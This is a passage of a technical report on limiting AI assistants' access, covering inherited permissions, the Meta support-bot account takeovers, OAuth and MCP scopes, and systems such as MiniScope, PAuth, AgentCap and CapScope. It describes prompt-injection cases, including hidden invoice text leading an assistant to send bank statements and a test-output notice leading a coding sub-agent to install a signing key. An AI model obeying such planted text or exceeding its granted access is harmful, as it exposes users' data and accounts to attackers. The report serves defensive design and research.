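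An account like this can start with no access, and people then share only what it needs. The user in the invoice case could give the assistant's account one folder of supplier invoices. If the hidden text led the assistant to search for bank statements, it would find none. Any mail the assistant sent would come from its own address, so the user could tell it apart from their own. For one user and a narrow job, this comes close to issuing a subset of the user's permissions, except that the access stays in place between tasks.

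Letting an assistant act under its own permissions becomes risky when several people can send it requests. *Agentic AI Architecture and Identity Implications using Microsoft Entra*, from the technology consultancy WWT, considers a "Research-agent" that holds its own token. It finds this reasonable for a batch job with no person involved, but much worse once someone types a request into a chat window, because the token isn't limited to what that person may see. If the account can read every contract in the company, a temporary employee can ask the assistant to summarise any of them. This needs no hidden text, and the file store will allow each read because the assistant's account has permission.

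Something similar happens when an agent runs on the credentials of the person who built it. If a finance manager builds an expenses assistant with their own login and shares it with the department, everyone who uses it has some of the manager's access. In a July 2026 roadmap entry for Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents, Microsoft (2026) lists a feature, then still in development, to stop people sharing such agents. Microsoft's reasons include privilege escalation and unintended access. The feature fits Microsoft's defence of inheritance, which depends on the assistant having the permissions of the person asking.

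Designers have little research on this question to guide them. Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposed systems in which users set an agent's permissions, and only one dealt with malicious users of a shared agent. In customer service, they point out, if one customer's wishes alone could determine what the agent may do, that customer could use it to attack others.

Separate accounts may also share a point of failure. In Entra, an administrator creates agent identities from a template called a blueprint. Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) explains that the blueprint holds the sign-in credentials, while each agent identity holds its own permissions. An attacker who steals one blueprint's credentials may therefore be able to act as every agent made from it. Microsoft reduces the damage by blocking agent identities from holding some high-risk permissions, but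 the agents still depend on the same credentials.

### The Meta support bot

In June 2026, Meta's AI support assistant provided a real example of an assistant with authority that its users lacked. Krebs on Security (2026), the site of the journalist Brian Krebs, reported that attackers had used it to take over Instagram accounts, including those of the Obama White House and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force. According to 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, Meta had announced in March that the assistant would be able to reset passwords and perform other account maintenance.

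Krebs's account of the method comes from a video that pro-Iranian hackers posted on Telegram. The attacker connected through a network address near the target's usual location, asked for a password reset, and chose to chat with the assistant. The attacker then told it to link the account to a new email address. The assistant sent that address a one-time code that let the attacker set a new password.

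In its *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, Meta wrote that the assistant "worked properly and functioned as intended" and attributed the fault to a bug in a separate piece of code. Users could ask for a reset link by email. That code did not check whether the address they supplied belonged to the account, so the system sent the link to whatever address the requester gave.

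The two accounts differ over whether the attacker received a code or a link, and over where the blame lies. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher quoted by Krebs on Security, compares support bots to human staff a caller can talk into giving access. If Meta is right, the attackers did not need to persuade the bot, because an ordinary web form with the same missing check would also have sent the link. Meta has an interest in saying that its AI was not at fault, though it was writing to a state official who could act on a false statement. Both accounts agree that the system changed access to an account for someone who had not shown that it was theirs, which is what matters for permissions.

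The assistant could not have inherited the requester's access, because people use account recovery when they cannot log in. It needed its own authority, which also covered other people's accounts. This made it a confused deputy, because outsiders could use that authority just by asking. The assistant read no planted text, so a prompt injection filter would not have helped.

Gizmodo's *Meta Says Thousands of Instagram Accounts Were Breached* reports, citing a filing in Maine, that the breach affected 20,225 people. It began on 17 April, and Meta discovered it on 31 May. The total may be somewhat high. Meta described its count of 37 users in Nebraska as an upper bound because some of the people who reset passwords through the tool may have owned the accounts. The newsletter This Week in Security reports that attackers could also reach direct messages and linked accounts.

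Two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, stopped the attack on accounts whose owners had turned it on, according to both the hackers and Meta. The assistant could help someone get a new password but could not supply the second proof, so a check outside its authority limited the damage.

Meta turned the assistant off the day it identified the attacks, and cancelled the outstanding reset links. Before relaunching it, the company plans to add a check that compares each email address with the account's existing details. The assistant will still be able to start a reset for any account, but the check will test whether each request is legitimate. An assistant that acts under its own authority needs such a test for every action that affects someone's data, and software outside the model has to run it.

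### Checking everyone who influenced an action

One remedy for a shared account is to require that the person asking also has permission for the action. *Conflux* (Buckley and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) extends this to everyone whose text influenced the assistant. It uses "principal" for a user or another agent that can write information, and defines privilege escalation as an action that at least one influencing principal had no permission to perform. The system allows an action a only when every principal who influenced it has permission to perform it, or formally, when P(u, a) holds for every u in I(a), where I(a) is the set of principals who influenced a and P(u, a) means that principal u may perform a.

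In the invoice case, the user and the supplier have both influenced the call that sends the bank statements. The supplier has no right to send mail from the user's account, so the software refuses the call without having to detect whether the email contained an attack.

The paper also proves that a system cannot get this guarantee from the text alone. Suppose that an assistant reads the same document in two runs, and that the document's author has permission for the resulting action in only one of them. A defence with fixed rules, based only on the user's request and the model's input, must make the same decision both times, so it will either allow the unauthorised action or refuse the authorised one. The system therefore has to record separately who wrote the document. This supports the critics of inheritance, since a permission check that covers only the user's account also lacks that information.

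The rule can also block legitimate work. In the paper's example, Ava asks an assistant to update a customer record with the status given in Ben's report. The software allows the update only if Ben also has permission to change that record. An action that Ava needs may succeed if the assistant takes it before reading Ben's text, but fail if the assistant takes it afterwards.

The drawback would be greater for a personal mailbox, where most senders have no permissions at all. Once the assistant had read the supplier's email, it could not forward the invoice to the user's accountant, even if the user asked it to. The design lets one person lend another permission for a particular action, but Buckley and Schroeder de Witt have not enabled this in the running system.

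The guarantee also depends on an accurate record of every author who influenced the model, which is hard to keep when a user saves a supplier's PDF as their own file. It does not cover someone who misuses permissions they really hold. The proof covers a formal model of the system, and the tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark for injection attacks, involved only reading data, so they don't show how the rule performs when an assistant sends mail or changes records.

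### Three claims behind "design flaw"

People who call inherited access a design flaw may mean any of three things, and each needs different evidence and a different fix.

They may mean that access is too broad, so the assistant can reach material that neither it nor its user needs. Microsoft's warnings about oversharing support this for workplaces. Microsoft has some interest in blaming its customers' settings, and its guidance gives no figures for how often oversharing leads to harm, but the mechanism is simple and administrators can check for it. They can correct file permissions, hide sensitive sites from the assistant, delete old data and, as Microsoft also advises, make sure every site has an owner. None of this helps in the invoice case, because the user has good reason to keep their own bank statements.

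They may mean that access is not tied to a task. In the invoice case, a question about one supplier in principle gives the assistant access to the whole file store. The best real evidence is Meta's assistant, which had authority over many accounts although each conversation concerned only one. A designer can issue a subset of permissions for each task, or check each call against the request that led to it. The subset stops the theft only when the task does not need the sensitive data. If the user asks the assistant to compare the invoice with their bank statements, the subset has to include the statements, and the supplier's hidden text may then get the assistant to send them out.

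Or they may mean that the assistant has this access while also handling untrusted text and having an open sink. This claim has the most evidence behind it, including Willison's list and the four sets of Copilot flaws, but it counts least against inheritance itself. Stopping outsiders' text from reaching the model, or closing every sink, would prevent this kind of theft even if the assistant kept the user's full permissions. Microsoft tried to close the sinks in Copilot, but researchers kept finding ones it had missed. While any sink remained open, inherited access determined how much an attacker could take through it.

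The evidence supports Microsoft's rule as an upper limit. An assistant working for a user should never exceed that user's permissions, and the shared accounts show what can happen when it does. The evidence does not support using this as the only limit, and Microsoft also relies on approvals and closed sinks. A designer who has to choose one arrangement for the invoice assistant should use delegation, with the user's permissions as the maximum, and grant only read access to the supplier's messages for the task, with no access to the file store or the send-mail tool. An injected instruction could then reach only those messages, though it could still send them out through an image in the reply.

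## Narrowing what the assistant can reach for each task

Neither Gmail nor Outlook offers a permission limited to one supplier's messages, so a designer who wants the invoice assistant to reach only those has to build the restriction from tokens that expire or work at only one service, permissions the assistant requests when it needs them, and software that filters the mailbox before the model sees it. Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* recommends restricting access this way before adding attack detection, because the restriction works whatever the model does.

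### What a scope can express

Most connectors get their tokens through a standard protocol called OAuth. The provider lists the methods that each scope permits, where a method is a single operation such as "open message". It accepts a request only if one of the token's scopes covers the requested method.

*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this check is weak because a scope controls which operation a program may call but not the values it passes. If a user asks an assistant to send $100 to Bob, the bank can only grant permission to make transfers, which covers any amount and any recipient. Similarly, a "read mail" scope doesn't limit which messages the assistant can read, because the choice of message is one of those values.

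Providers occasionally define finer scopes. Li, Tian and Jin (2026) note in *OAuthHub* that Google Calendar has one that reveals only when the user is free or busy. They found no comparable Gmail scope for an Uber feature that collects itineraries from flight confirmation emails, so the app has to request access to every message. Of 62 apps that connect to Google accounts, they judged that 50 requested more access than they needed. They inferred each app's needs from its description, so the count depends on their reading, but it suggests that much excess access comes from the limited scopes providers offer and would persist even if every developer were careful.

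Sharma and colleagues doubt that longer lists would solve the problem, because there are too many combinations of suppliers, folders and date ranges to list in advance, and some values become known only during the task. They propose checking each call's arguments against the user's request instead.

### Tokens that expire, and tokens for one service

The Model Context Protocol (2026) security rules advise servers to issue short-lived tokens, which limits how long a thief can use a token copied from a log. This does not help in the invoice case, where the attacker never holds a token and the assistant itself makes the calls within seconds, while its token is still valid.

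Short-lived tokens also do little if the operator can renew them indefinitely. According to Li and colleagues, most providers withdraw an app's access only after six months without use. Of the 62 apps they studied, 36 needed data only when the user did something, 7 only at installation, and 19 on a schedule. An assistant answering a question about an invoice is like the first group, since it needs data only when the user asks. The operator could therefore discard the access token after each answer and keep the renewal token in storage that the model's tools cannot reach.

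Binding a token to one service prevents its reuse at another. The assistant's software names the server it wants to contact, and each server refuses any token issued for another. Someone who runs a dishonest web-search tool then cannot open the user's mailbox with a token the assistant sent to the tool. But a model with valid tokens for two services can still read from one and write to the other.

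### Asking for more access when the task needs it

The November 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol (2025) added a way for an assistant to start with few scopes and gain others as it works. When a call needs more than the token allows, the server refuses it and names the missing scopes. The client then asks the user to approve them and retries the call. If the invoice assistant starts with only a reading scope and hidden text makes it call the send-mail tool, the server refuses the call and the client asks the user for permission to send. A user who only asked about a payment date then has some chance of noticing the attack.

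Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the revision of 28 July, tells clients to request their old scopes along with any new ones, so that they keep permissions they still need. It describes no step for giving scopes up. An assistant that once needed to send an email may keep that permission through months of questions that do not require it, unless the designer starts each task with a new token that has fewer scopes.

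The starting set can also be too large. If a server does not state which scopes a request needs, the client asks for every scope on the server's published list. The Model Context Protocol project's security guidance defends this by arguing that a general-purpose client cannot know which scopes matter, while the user and the issuing server can decide at the consent screen. This defence fails in a product like ChatGPT, where the user must accept all of an app's permissions or none. The same guidance describes publishing every possible scope on that list as a common mistake, so how much access a client requests depends on how carefully each server's developer wrote the list.

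### What the Model Context Protocol requires and leaves out

Authorisation is optional in the Model Context Protocol. Servers reached over the web that support it "should" follow the protocol's authorisation specification. Servers that run on the user's own computer and exchange text directly with the assistant should instead take their credentials from the computer's settings, and the rules on scopes don't apply to them.

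For web servers that support it, the strictest rules govern where tokens go. A client must name the server it wants a token for, and a server must reject tokens issued for any other server and must not pass them on. Limits on what a token permits are mostly recommended rather than required. A mail server that offered one scope for everything could still conform, although the guidance warns against this.

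The specification covers the transaction between client and server but has little on the task. Tigera's *MCP's Auth Hardening*, about the July release candidate, lists agent identity, per-request authorisation, delegation and audit among the matters left to whoever deploys the protocol. Tigera sells security software and so has an interest in finding gaps, but the specification's own list of standards includes neither the token exchange used for delegation nor structured authorisation requests. Optional extensions can add mechanisms. The Agentic AI Foundation also notes that OAuth records consent once, while an agent may act on it hundreds of calls later. The assistant's own software has to check whether the user still wants the action.

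### Structured authorisation requests

RFC 9396, an internet standard for Rich Authorization Requests, could in principle express the invoice restriction. Instead of a scope name, a program sends a structured description with fields for the type of access, the permitted actions and the resource. A mail provider could define fields for sender and date, show their values on the consent screen, and refuse requests for messages that don't match.

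However, the provider has to do that work. Li and colleagues describe such changes as hard to make, because providers must keep existing apps running and give long notice before they withdraw anything. Sharma and colleagues object that each call with new values needs its own approval, so users end up confirming every step. This is a serious problem for payments, where amounts and recipients vary, but it matters less for reading one supplier's mail, since a single approval could cover all the messages.

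*OAuthHub* works without providers having to offer narrower permissions. It runs on the user's phone or computer, which holds the broad permission. It fetches the data, filters it on the device, and passes on only what the app's developer has declared.

### Choosing the smallest set of scopes

When only the provider's scopes are available, software can at least pick the smallest set that covers the task. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this without relying on a model's judgement. The system reads the provider's documentation to find which methods each scope permits, and ranks scope B above scope A if B permits everything A does and more.

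The assistant submits a plan of the calls it intends to make, and MiniScope chooses scopes by solving an integer program, an optimisation problem whose variables take only whole-number values. Each scope v has a variable x(v), equal to 1 if the token will include it and 0 if not, and a cost, which is the number of methods it permits. The solver minimises

Σ cost(v) · x(v)

on the condition that, for every call in the plan, at least one chosen scope permits it. Scopes the user has already granted stay fixed at 1.

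A hypothetical provider might have a "read" scope covering 5 methods, a "send" scope covering 2, and a "full" scope covering 12, including all those in the other two. For a plan that searches and opens mail, the solver picks "read". If the plan also sends a reply, the solver picks "read" and "send", whose total of 7 is still below 12. Real catalogues need a solver because many methods fall under several scopes, as 24 of Google Calendar's 37 do, and choosing the narrowest scope for each call separately does not always give the smallest total.

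MiniScope asks the user to approve any new scopes, keeps the real credentials away from the model, and checks every call against what the user granted. Zhu and colleagues tested it on ten real applications, including Gmail, Outlook and Slack, with requests written by a language model. It added 1–6% to running time. When they had language models choose the scopes instead, commercial models found the smallest set in 70–83% of cases and open-source models in 20–34%. For tasks spanning several applications, using a model also raised the total time from about 5 seconds to more than 20 and cost an extra $0.063 per request.

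They also ran the solver on the connectors that ChatGPT and Claude offered in late 2025, and found six that requested more access than their tools required. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested scopes covering 50 methods when 32 would have been enough. The extra methods included ones for changing and deleting mail, although the product presented the connector as read-only.

MiniScope guarantees that an assistant stays within the scopes the user has granted, but not that it uses them as the user intended. If the assistant can only read a mailbox, an email telling it to delete messages triggers a request for a new permission, which the user can refuse, but an email telling it to search for login codes does not, because the reading scope already permits the search. Zhu and colleagues exclude such attacks from the system's aims so that it interrupts users less often.

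### When no single set is smallest

MiniScope always returns an answer, but the answer depends on the chosen cost function. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, examined how often the provider's own tables determine the answer without a cost function. The Google catalogue covers 517 programming interfaces with 23,852 methods, and 46% of the methods accept any of several scopes. One method lists 73 alternatives. A developer needs only one of them, and Google leaves the choice to the developer.

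Xu compares grants (sets of scopes) by the methods they permit. One grant is smaller than another only if the other permits all the same methods and more. A grant is minimal for a task if it suffices and no smaller grant does. Two minimal grants can each permit a method the other does not, so neither is smaller.

Either of two minimal grants lets a program read the settings of a project in BigQuery, Google's data analysis service. The "bigquery" scope permits 286 methods, of which 144 change something. A read-only scope for Google's whole cloud platform permits 565 methods, of which Xu's classification counts 61 as changing something. A score based on the number of methods, like MiniScope's, favours the first, but a designer worried about unwanted changes would prefer the second.

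This happened in 3.2% of tasks built from Google's tables and in 29.8–33.3% of those built from the tables for Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's mail, files and workplace services. For example, one minimal grant for editing a message in a Teams channel permits 6 operations, while another permits 265. Microsoft publishes a risk level from 1 to 4 for its permissions, but in the two main types of access it gave 67–74% of the incomparable pairs the same level.

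Xu generated the tasks from the structure of the tables, so these rates describe the catalogues, not how often a working assistant runs into the problem. The result is still evidence against letting the model choose alone. Six leading models, offered a mixture of grants, picked a minimal one in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions, but in 22.1% another option was at least as good on all four of Xu's risk measures and better on at least one. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant.

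Xu's findings are more favourable to adding scopes one step at a time. In 23,448 simulated Google workflows, a program that took the narrowest scope at each step ended with the smallest grant for the whole workflow at least 98.8% of the time.

Both papers count the methods a scope permits, which tells a designer little about how much data the assistant can reach. For example, MiniScope ranks Google Calendar's scopes for reading only public events, or only the user's own, as more sensitive than the general scope for reading events, because they permit more methods. Even the best choice of scope for the invoice task would still give the assistant access to all 40,000 messages.

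### Giving the model only the data it needs

In an early design, *AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Yi and colleagues, 2024) limited the data directly by splitting an assistant into two models. The first sees the user's data and the task, and selects the items the task requires. The second talks to outsiders and receives only those items. The selection happens before any outsider's text arrives, so outsiders cannot influence it.

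They tested the two-model design against a third party that invents a reason for wanting more data, such as an alien invasion that makes the user's data necessary to save the Earth. After a single such message, an ordinary assistant using Google's Gemini Ultra protected 45% of the private data, down from 94%. The two-model design protected 97%. The test used only one question and answer, and invented profiles made of labelled fields, such as a name or an allergy.

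A mailbox is harder to divide in this way. If the selecting model has to read emails to decide which ones matter, it also reads the supplier's hidden text, and the separation no longer protects it. Email selection therefore has to rely on the user's request and on facts that ordinary software can check, such as the sender's address and the date.

### The invoice case

The designer can put a small program between the model and the mailbox. The program holds the token that can read the whole mailbox, and gives the model one search tool restricted to a fixed sender and date range. It sets the sender before the model reads any mail, either by matching the supplier's name in the user's question against the user's contacts or by asking the user to pick an address. The model must not be able to change the sender afterwards, because text hidden in an email could instruct it to do so.

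If the supplier writes about twice a week, a filter for that sender and the last 90 days leaves about 26 messages within the assistant's reach, or roughly one in every 1,500.

| What the assistant can use | Messages in reach | What injected text could still take from the mailbox |
|---|---|---|
| Mailbox-wide reading scope | 40,000 | Login codes, contracts and everything else |
| The same scope with a one-hour token | 40,000 | The same, since the theft takes seconds |
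| Search tool fixed to one sender and 90 days | 26 | The supplier's recent messages, with any replies quoted in them |

The filter reduces what an attacker gains by more than the count suggests, because whoever writes hidden text from the supplier's mailbox can probably read this correspondence already. The exceptions are a supplier employee who was not party to every exchange and a stranger who forges the supplier's address. The program should accept only senders the mail provider has authenticated, because anyone can type a supplier's name into the sender field.

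The filter covers only the mailbox, so hidden text could still make the assistant take data from the calendar, the file store or earlier conversations if the designer leaves them connected, and an image in the reply could carry that data out. The program's own token still opens the whole mailbox, so a bug in the program could expose all of it. Limiting access also cannot stop hidden text from making the assistant report a false payment date.

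### Signs that access is too narrow

Access that is too narrow is most visible when a task fails. For example, a search limited by sender and date may miss a supplier's latest invoice because a billing company sent it from a different address or because it is 120 days old. Worse, the assistant may find an earlier invoice from the expected address and confidently report its date as the latest. The search tool can reduce that risk by showing the sender and period it covered, so the user can see what it left out.

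Repeated requests for permission are another sign. Under Model Context Protocol rules, servers should name every scope an operation needs in one refusal, and clients should give up after a few attempts. The project's guidance also recommends adding related scopes that commonly go together, which reduces interruptions but makes access somewhat broader. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, Zhu and colleagues found that MiniScope prompted for confirmation on 18–60% of requests, depending on how cautious the simulated user was.

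Users who tire of approving many small requests may grant everything, and Sharma and colleagues expect those who cannot check them all to turn on automatic approval. But narrow requests can also be easier to accept. In an online study with 100 participants, Li and colleagues found people 56–78% less likely to deny fine-grained requests than the usual broad ones. The two claims are compatible, because a user may find one narrow request reassuring and still tire of approving many.

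*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends judging any such mechanism by its wrongful refusals and the burden on users as well as by the attacks it stops. A designer can log how many tasks fail for lack of access, how many extra requests each task causes, and how many users choose permanent approval. If the invoice tool often finds nothing, extending the period to a year would let it reach 104 messages, about a quarter of one per cent of the mailbox. Reconnecting the file store would also allow some failed tasks to succeed, but it would expose the bank statements to the hidden text again.

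## Checking each action before it runs

Suppose the user asks the invoice assistant to find the supplier's latest invoice, check the user's bank statement for the payment, and reply to the supplier with the payment date. The task needs both the statements and the send-mail tool, so narrowing access cannot remove either.

A list of tools determines which operations a model can propose. With per-call authorisation, software outside the model checks each proposed call, including its arguments, and decides whether it may run.

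### What common toolkits check by default

Mellafe Zuvic audited LlamaIndex, LangChain, LangChain's companion LangGraph, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which lets a model use the payment company Stripe. For LangChain, the audit traced the path from model output to tool call. None of the toolkits had a default check on argument values that would refuse a call if the values failed the check or the check itself broke.

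In LangChain, developers can attach functions that observe each call but cannot stop it. Developers can also add a human approval step, which is off by default. LlamaIndex checks that the named tool exists, then runs it with whatever arguments the model supplied. If the tool does not exist, LlamaIndex returns a message saying so to the model and sends no security alert. Stripe's toolkit offers a list of permitted actions and keys with limited permissions. Within those limits, it passes on whatever amount, customer and redirect address the model supplied. Stripe's own servers may add checks, but the audit did not cover them.

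Mellafe Zuvic does not call any of this a vulnerability, because the toolkits leave the decision to the developer by design. The risk is that a developer assumes the toolkit makes it. In a demonstration, fixed text replaced the output of a manipulated model and contained a request to change a merchant's payout account to the attacker's. LangChain's normal path made the change in a simulated merchant system.

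### ScopeGate

Mellafe Zuvic's own control, ScopeGate, refused the same call. It takes the tool's name, the arguments and some information from trusted software, and goes through these steps in order:

1. The tool must appear in the policy, which an operator has written in advance.
2. Each argument that has a list of permitted values must match one of them. For the payout account, the list contains the merchant's verified accounts.
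3. A payment or refund must be a finite number between zero and a fixed ceiling.
4. If the policy requires it, a tool that changes something must come with a one-time key from trusted software, so that a repeated call cannot pay twice.
5. The call runs only if it has passed every step, and an error in the checking code counts as a refusal.

In one test, ScopeGate allowed none of 48 prepared attacks, which used tricks such as look-alike letters, invisible characters, altered tool names and strange amounts. In another, a language model acted as the attacker for 40 rounds and was given the reason for each refusal before trying again. ScopeGate allowed none of its 29 unauthorised attempts.

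For code that compares an account number with a list, such tests mainly show whether the comparison has bugs. An earlier version had a bug that made it accept an amount given as "not a number", a special value that computers do not treat as greater than any ceiling. ScopeGate also allowed all ten legitimate calls in the benign test, but ten is too few to show that wrongful refusals are rare. If the calls were independent, a control that wrongly refused one legitimate call in four would still allow all ten about one time in twenty. One independent researcher wrote the control, the attacks and the tests, and the payments were simulated, so others need to confirm the figures on a live system.

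An operator can list a merchant's few payout accounts, but people using a mail assistant regularly write to new recipients. A fixed list would block many of their legitimate messages, so the permitted recipients have to come from what the user asks for.

### Deriving permission from the user's request

Sharma and colleagues propose a system called PAuth, in which the user's request determines what the assistant is permitted to do. In their example, a user asks an assistant to pay a quarter of their Citi credit card balance from their Chase account if the balance is over $1,000. The user signs the text so that the assistant cannot alter it, and each bank receives a copy. A language model on Chase's server translates the request into a short program. Ordinary software then extracts a "slice", which contains only the parts of the program that determine the call Chase should expect. Here, that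 call is a transfer to Citi of a quarter of the balance, only if the balance exceeds $1,000.

Chase cannot trust the assistant to report the balance correctly, so Citi signs the figure it returns, together with a record of the call that produced it. For a balance of $1,200, Chase checks the signature, confirms that the balance exceeds $1,000, calculates a transfer of $300 and compares that with the transfer the assistant has requested. A transfer of $301, or of $300 to someone else, does not match, so Chase asks the user whether to proceed.

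The translating model receives the request and the descriptions of the available tools, but no emails or web pages. If it fails three times to produce a valid program, the server authorises nothing. When a request depends on information stored elsewhere, such as "email the third address in my contacts file", PAuth treats the missing value as unknown and asks the user about the call. An assistant can avoid this interruption by looking up the address first and asking the user to sign a new version of the request that includes it.

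Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks, mostly from AgentDojo, and on 634 calls that departed from those tasks by changing an amount or recipient, using a different tool or skipping a condition. PAuth stopped all 634 calls to ask the user, so the protection still depends on the user saying no. All 100 tasks ran without a question when the researchers rewrote them to state every detail, compared with 71 in the original wording. The results were the same on OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own machines, with each set of tools on its own server.

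The rewriting makes the perfect score less impressive, because a user who could supply the added details would have less need of an assistant. For example, one AgentDojo task asks the assistant to invite a new colleague to Slack and add her to "the necessary channels", with the details in a message. The rewritten task gives her name, her address and the two channels.

PAuth also requires every service involved to read the user's whole request. In the invoice case, the mail provider would learn that the user was checking a bank statement. Each service would have to run a model too, which cost between 0.2 and 3.8 cents per task in the tests. Sharma and colleagues suggest that an organisation could instead run a trusted intermediary that holds the ordinary access tokens and makes the checks. The mail provider would then not have to change anything, but the protection would depend entirely on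 the intermediary.

Progent (Shi and colleagues, 2025) also uses a model to write a policy from the request. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) describes the policy as a list of permitted tools with constraints on their arguments. The policy uses JSON Schema, a standard notation for stating which values a field may take, and software between the assistant and its tools checks each call against the list. For the supplier reply, the policy could permit the send-mail tool with the recipient fixed to the supplier's address.

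Progent checks only the arguments that the policy mentions. If a rule for payments fixes the amount but leaves out the recipient, the money can go to anyone. PAuth's slices specify every argument, which prevents this kind of omission.

### A capability for each request

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a system that issues a new capability for each call. The model proposes a call and picks a purpose for it from a fixed list. If the call satisfies the operator's policy, the system issues a signed token that names the assistant, session, action, resource and purpose. The token expires after a set time or number of uses. A gateway in front of the tool verifies the token before passing on the call.

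In one sample banking policy, a payment token lasts 30 seconds and works once. To get one, the assistant must already hold a valid token for reading the balance, and the recipient must appear in trusted text such as the user's request. The software can check this because it labels each value with its source. If the account number appears only in text that a tool retrieved, the assistant gets no token. The assistant's stated purpose provides much weaker protection, since the model chooses it and hidden text can influence the choice.

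AgentCap also keeps a trust score for each assistant, which starts at 0.8 and falls by 30% after every refusal. After three refusals in a row, the software withdraws all of the assistant's permissions. This limits what a manipulated assistant can do, but it may also let attackers disrupt the user's work. The sample policy requires a score of at least 0.8 for payments, and one refusal lowers the starting score to 0.56. At the default rate of recovery, the assistant would need 79 normal actions to qualify again. A planted instruction that caused one refused call could therefore block the user's own payment.

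Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on AgentDojo, a benchmark of injection attacks. The attack success rate, the share of attacked tasks in which the assistant carried out the attacker's action, fell from 45.6% to 5.1% for GPT-4o and from 33.2% to zero for GPT-5.4. The share of ordinary tasks completed also fell, by 3.1 percentage points for GPT-4o and 7.2 for GPT-5.4. On InjecAgent, another benchmark of injection attacks, the attack success rate fell from 23.2% to 8.6% for GPT-4o and from 12.0% to zero for GPT-5.4.

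The remaining attacks on GPT-4o either aimed only to change the assistant's written answer, which no check on tool calls can catch, or used arguments and data fields that the policy left unprotected. GPT-5.4 ran under the same policy with the same gaps, so its zero partly reflects how the model behaved. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote the policies by hand from the benchmarks' tool and task descriptions. They ran each test once with the benchmarks' existing attacks, whereas an attacker who knew the policy would look for its gaps.

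They also ran Progent on AgentDojo. With GPT-4o, it completed 68% of ordinary tasks, compared with 78% for AgentCap, because its policies often permitted only the values the model had expected from the request. The comparison comes from a competitor, but it shows how a policy written in advance can be too narrow.

### Different authority for each part of an agent

A policy for a whole task has to permit everything that any step needs. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) addresses this problem for coding agents that divide work among sub-agents. In its example, a developer asks for some failing tests to be fixed. One sub-agent runs the tests and another edits the source code. An attacker has altered a test file so that its output includes a notice asking for a new signing key to be added to an ordinary source file. If both sub-agents can edit source code, the one that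 reads the notice can install the attacker's key.

CapScope starts with a model that reads only the developer's request and the names of the project's files, and predicts which files and commands the task needs. Ordinary software turns the prediction into the maximum set of permissions for the whole task before any sub-agent opens a file. Each sub-agent then receives a smaller set within that maximum, and the software checks its calls against that smaller set. The sub-agent that runs the tests has no permission to write source code, so it cannot install the key.

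Bouras and colleagues compared CapScope with three other arrangements on five small Python repair tasks. They put hidden instructions in five kinds of place, such as a README file or test output, and ran each combination three times. They counted an attack as successful if it left a specific marker on disk.

| Arrangement | Attacks that succeeded | Repairs completed | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
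| Every sub-agent can do everything | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 s |
| One fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 s |
| One policy for the task, shared by all sub-agents | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 s |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 s |

The fixed list hardly helped because the attacks were requests for ordinary project work, which the list did not forbid. The shared policy removed some unnecessary permissions, but every sub-agent still had the permissions the repair required.

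CapScope completed four fewer repairs than the unrestricted setup and took more than twice as long on average. Part of the delay came from the model repeating refused calls, which it did in 27 runs. Five runs reached the 900-second limit. A person watching could have stopped some of these earlier, but the tests had no user. In two of the seven failed repairs, the initial prediction had left out permission to edit the source code.

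Bouras and colleagues used one model and five small projects, so the figures may not carry over to larger work. CapScope also does not aim to keep data secret, so a sub-agent with permission to read one file and write another can copy data between them. An invoice assistant could use the same arrangement, with one part that reads supplier mail but cannot send any, and another that sends mail but cannot access the mailbox. The reading part would still have to pass on the payment date, and it could pass on hidden text too.

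### Who writes the policy

Operators can write rules before any attack, then review and test them. Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026), in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, divide the rule-writing between two parties. Whoever is responsible for the data limits what any agent may do with it, and whoever builds an agent can write a policy that tightens this limit but never loosens it. The rules can also depend on outside facts such as the time of day, so a software release after working hours might need approval.

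They tested this with simulated versions of Jira and ServiceNow, which organisations use to track work. They counted a failure when protected data reached the model, an exact protected value appeared in its answer, or a forbidden action went through. The policy reduced failures from 57.6% to 0.2%, but agents also fulfilled fewer requests, 60.9% instead of 79.1%. Four answers still contained a protected value that the model had never received but had reconstructed from other information. Millstone and colleagues work for Redpanda, a data company that runs a production version of the system, so they have an interest in the result.

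An operator's rules cannot include what only the user knows, such as which supplier a request concerns, and the user is unlikely to write a policy. But the user can choose an address from a list or sign a restatement of the request, as in PAuth, and software can turn that choice into a rule.

The remaining option is a model that reads only the user's request, as in PAuth, CapScope and Progent's first policy. Such a model can misunderstand the request, but an attacker who can only plant text in emails or files cannot influence what it writes.

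That protection ends if the model can change the policy after reading untrusted text. The check exists to catch calls that such text has caused, but if hidden text can make the model propose a payment to the attacker, it can also make the model propose a rule that permits the payment.

Progent can update its policy from tool results while a task runs. Bouras and colleagues write that the updates can narrow permissions automatically but need approval to widen them. Fei and colleagues found that Progent's own test scripts apply updates without confirmation. In eight of 80 sessions where an attacker's notice gave a bank account as plain information, such updates added permission to pay that account.

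Mellafe Zuvic goes further and holds that no part of a policy should come from any model's output, even output written before the task begins. This would exclude PAuth, CapScope and Progent. The circularity argument applies only to a model that an attacker can influence, so it does not support so strict a rule. But a model that seems isolated may still be open to influence, because the policy-writing model reads the descriptions of the connected tools, which other companies may have written. In 4 of 63 cases tested by Fei and colleagues, the policy permitted a tool that the attacker had registered, even though the text standing in for the request did not mention it. The designer should therefore treat tool descriptions from outside suppliers as untrusted, and let a model choose permissions only within a maximum that an operator has set.

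### When a summary replaces the user's words

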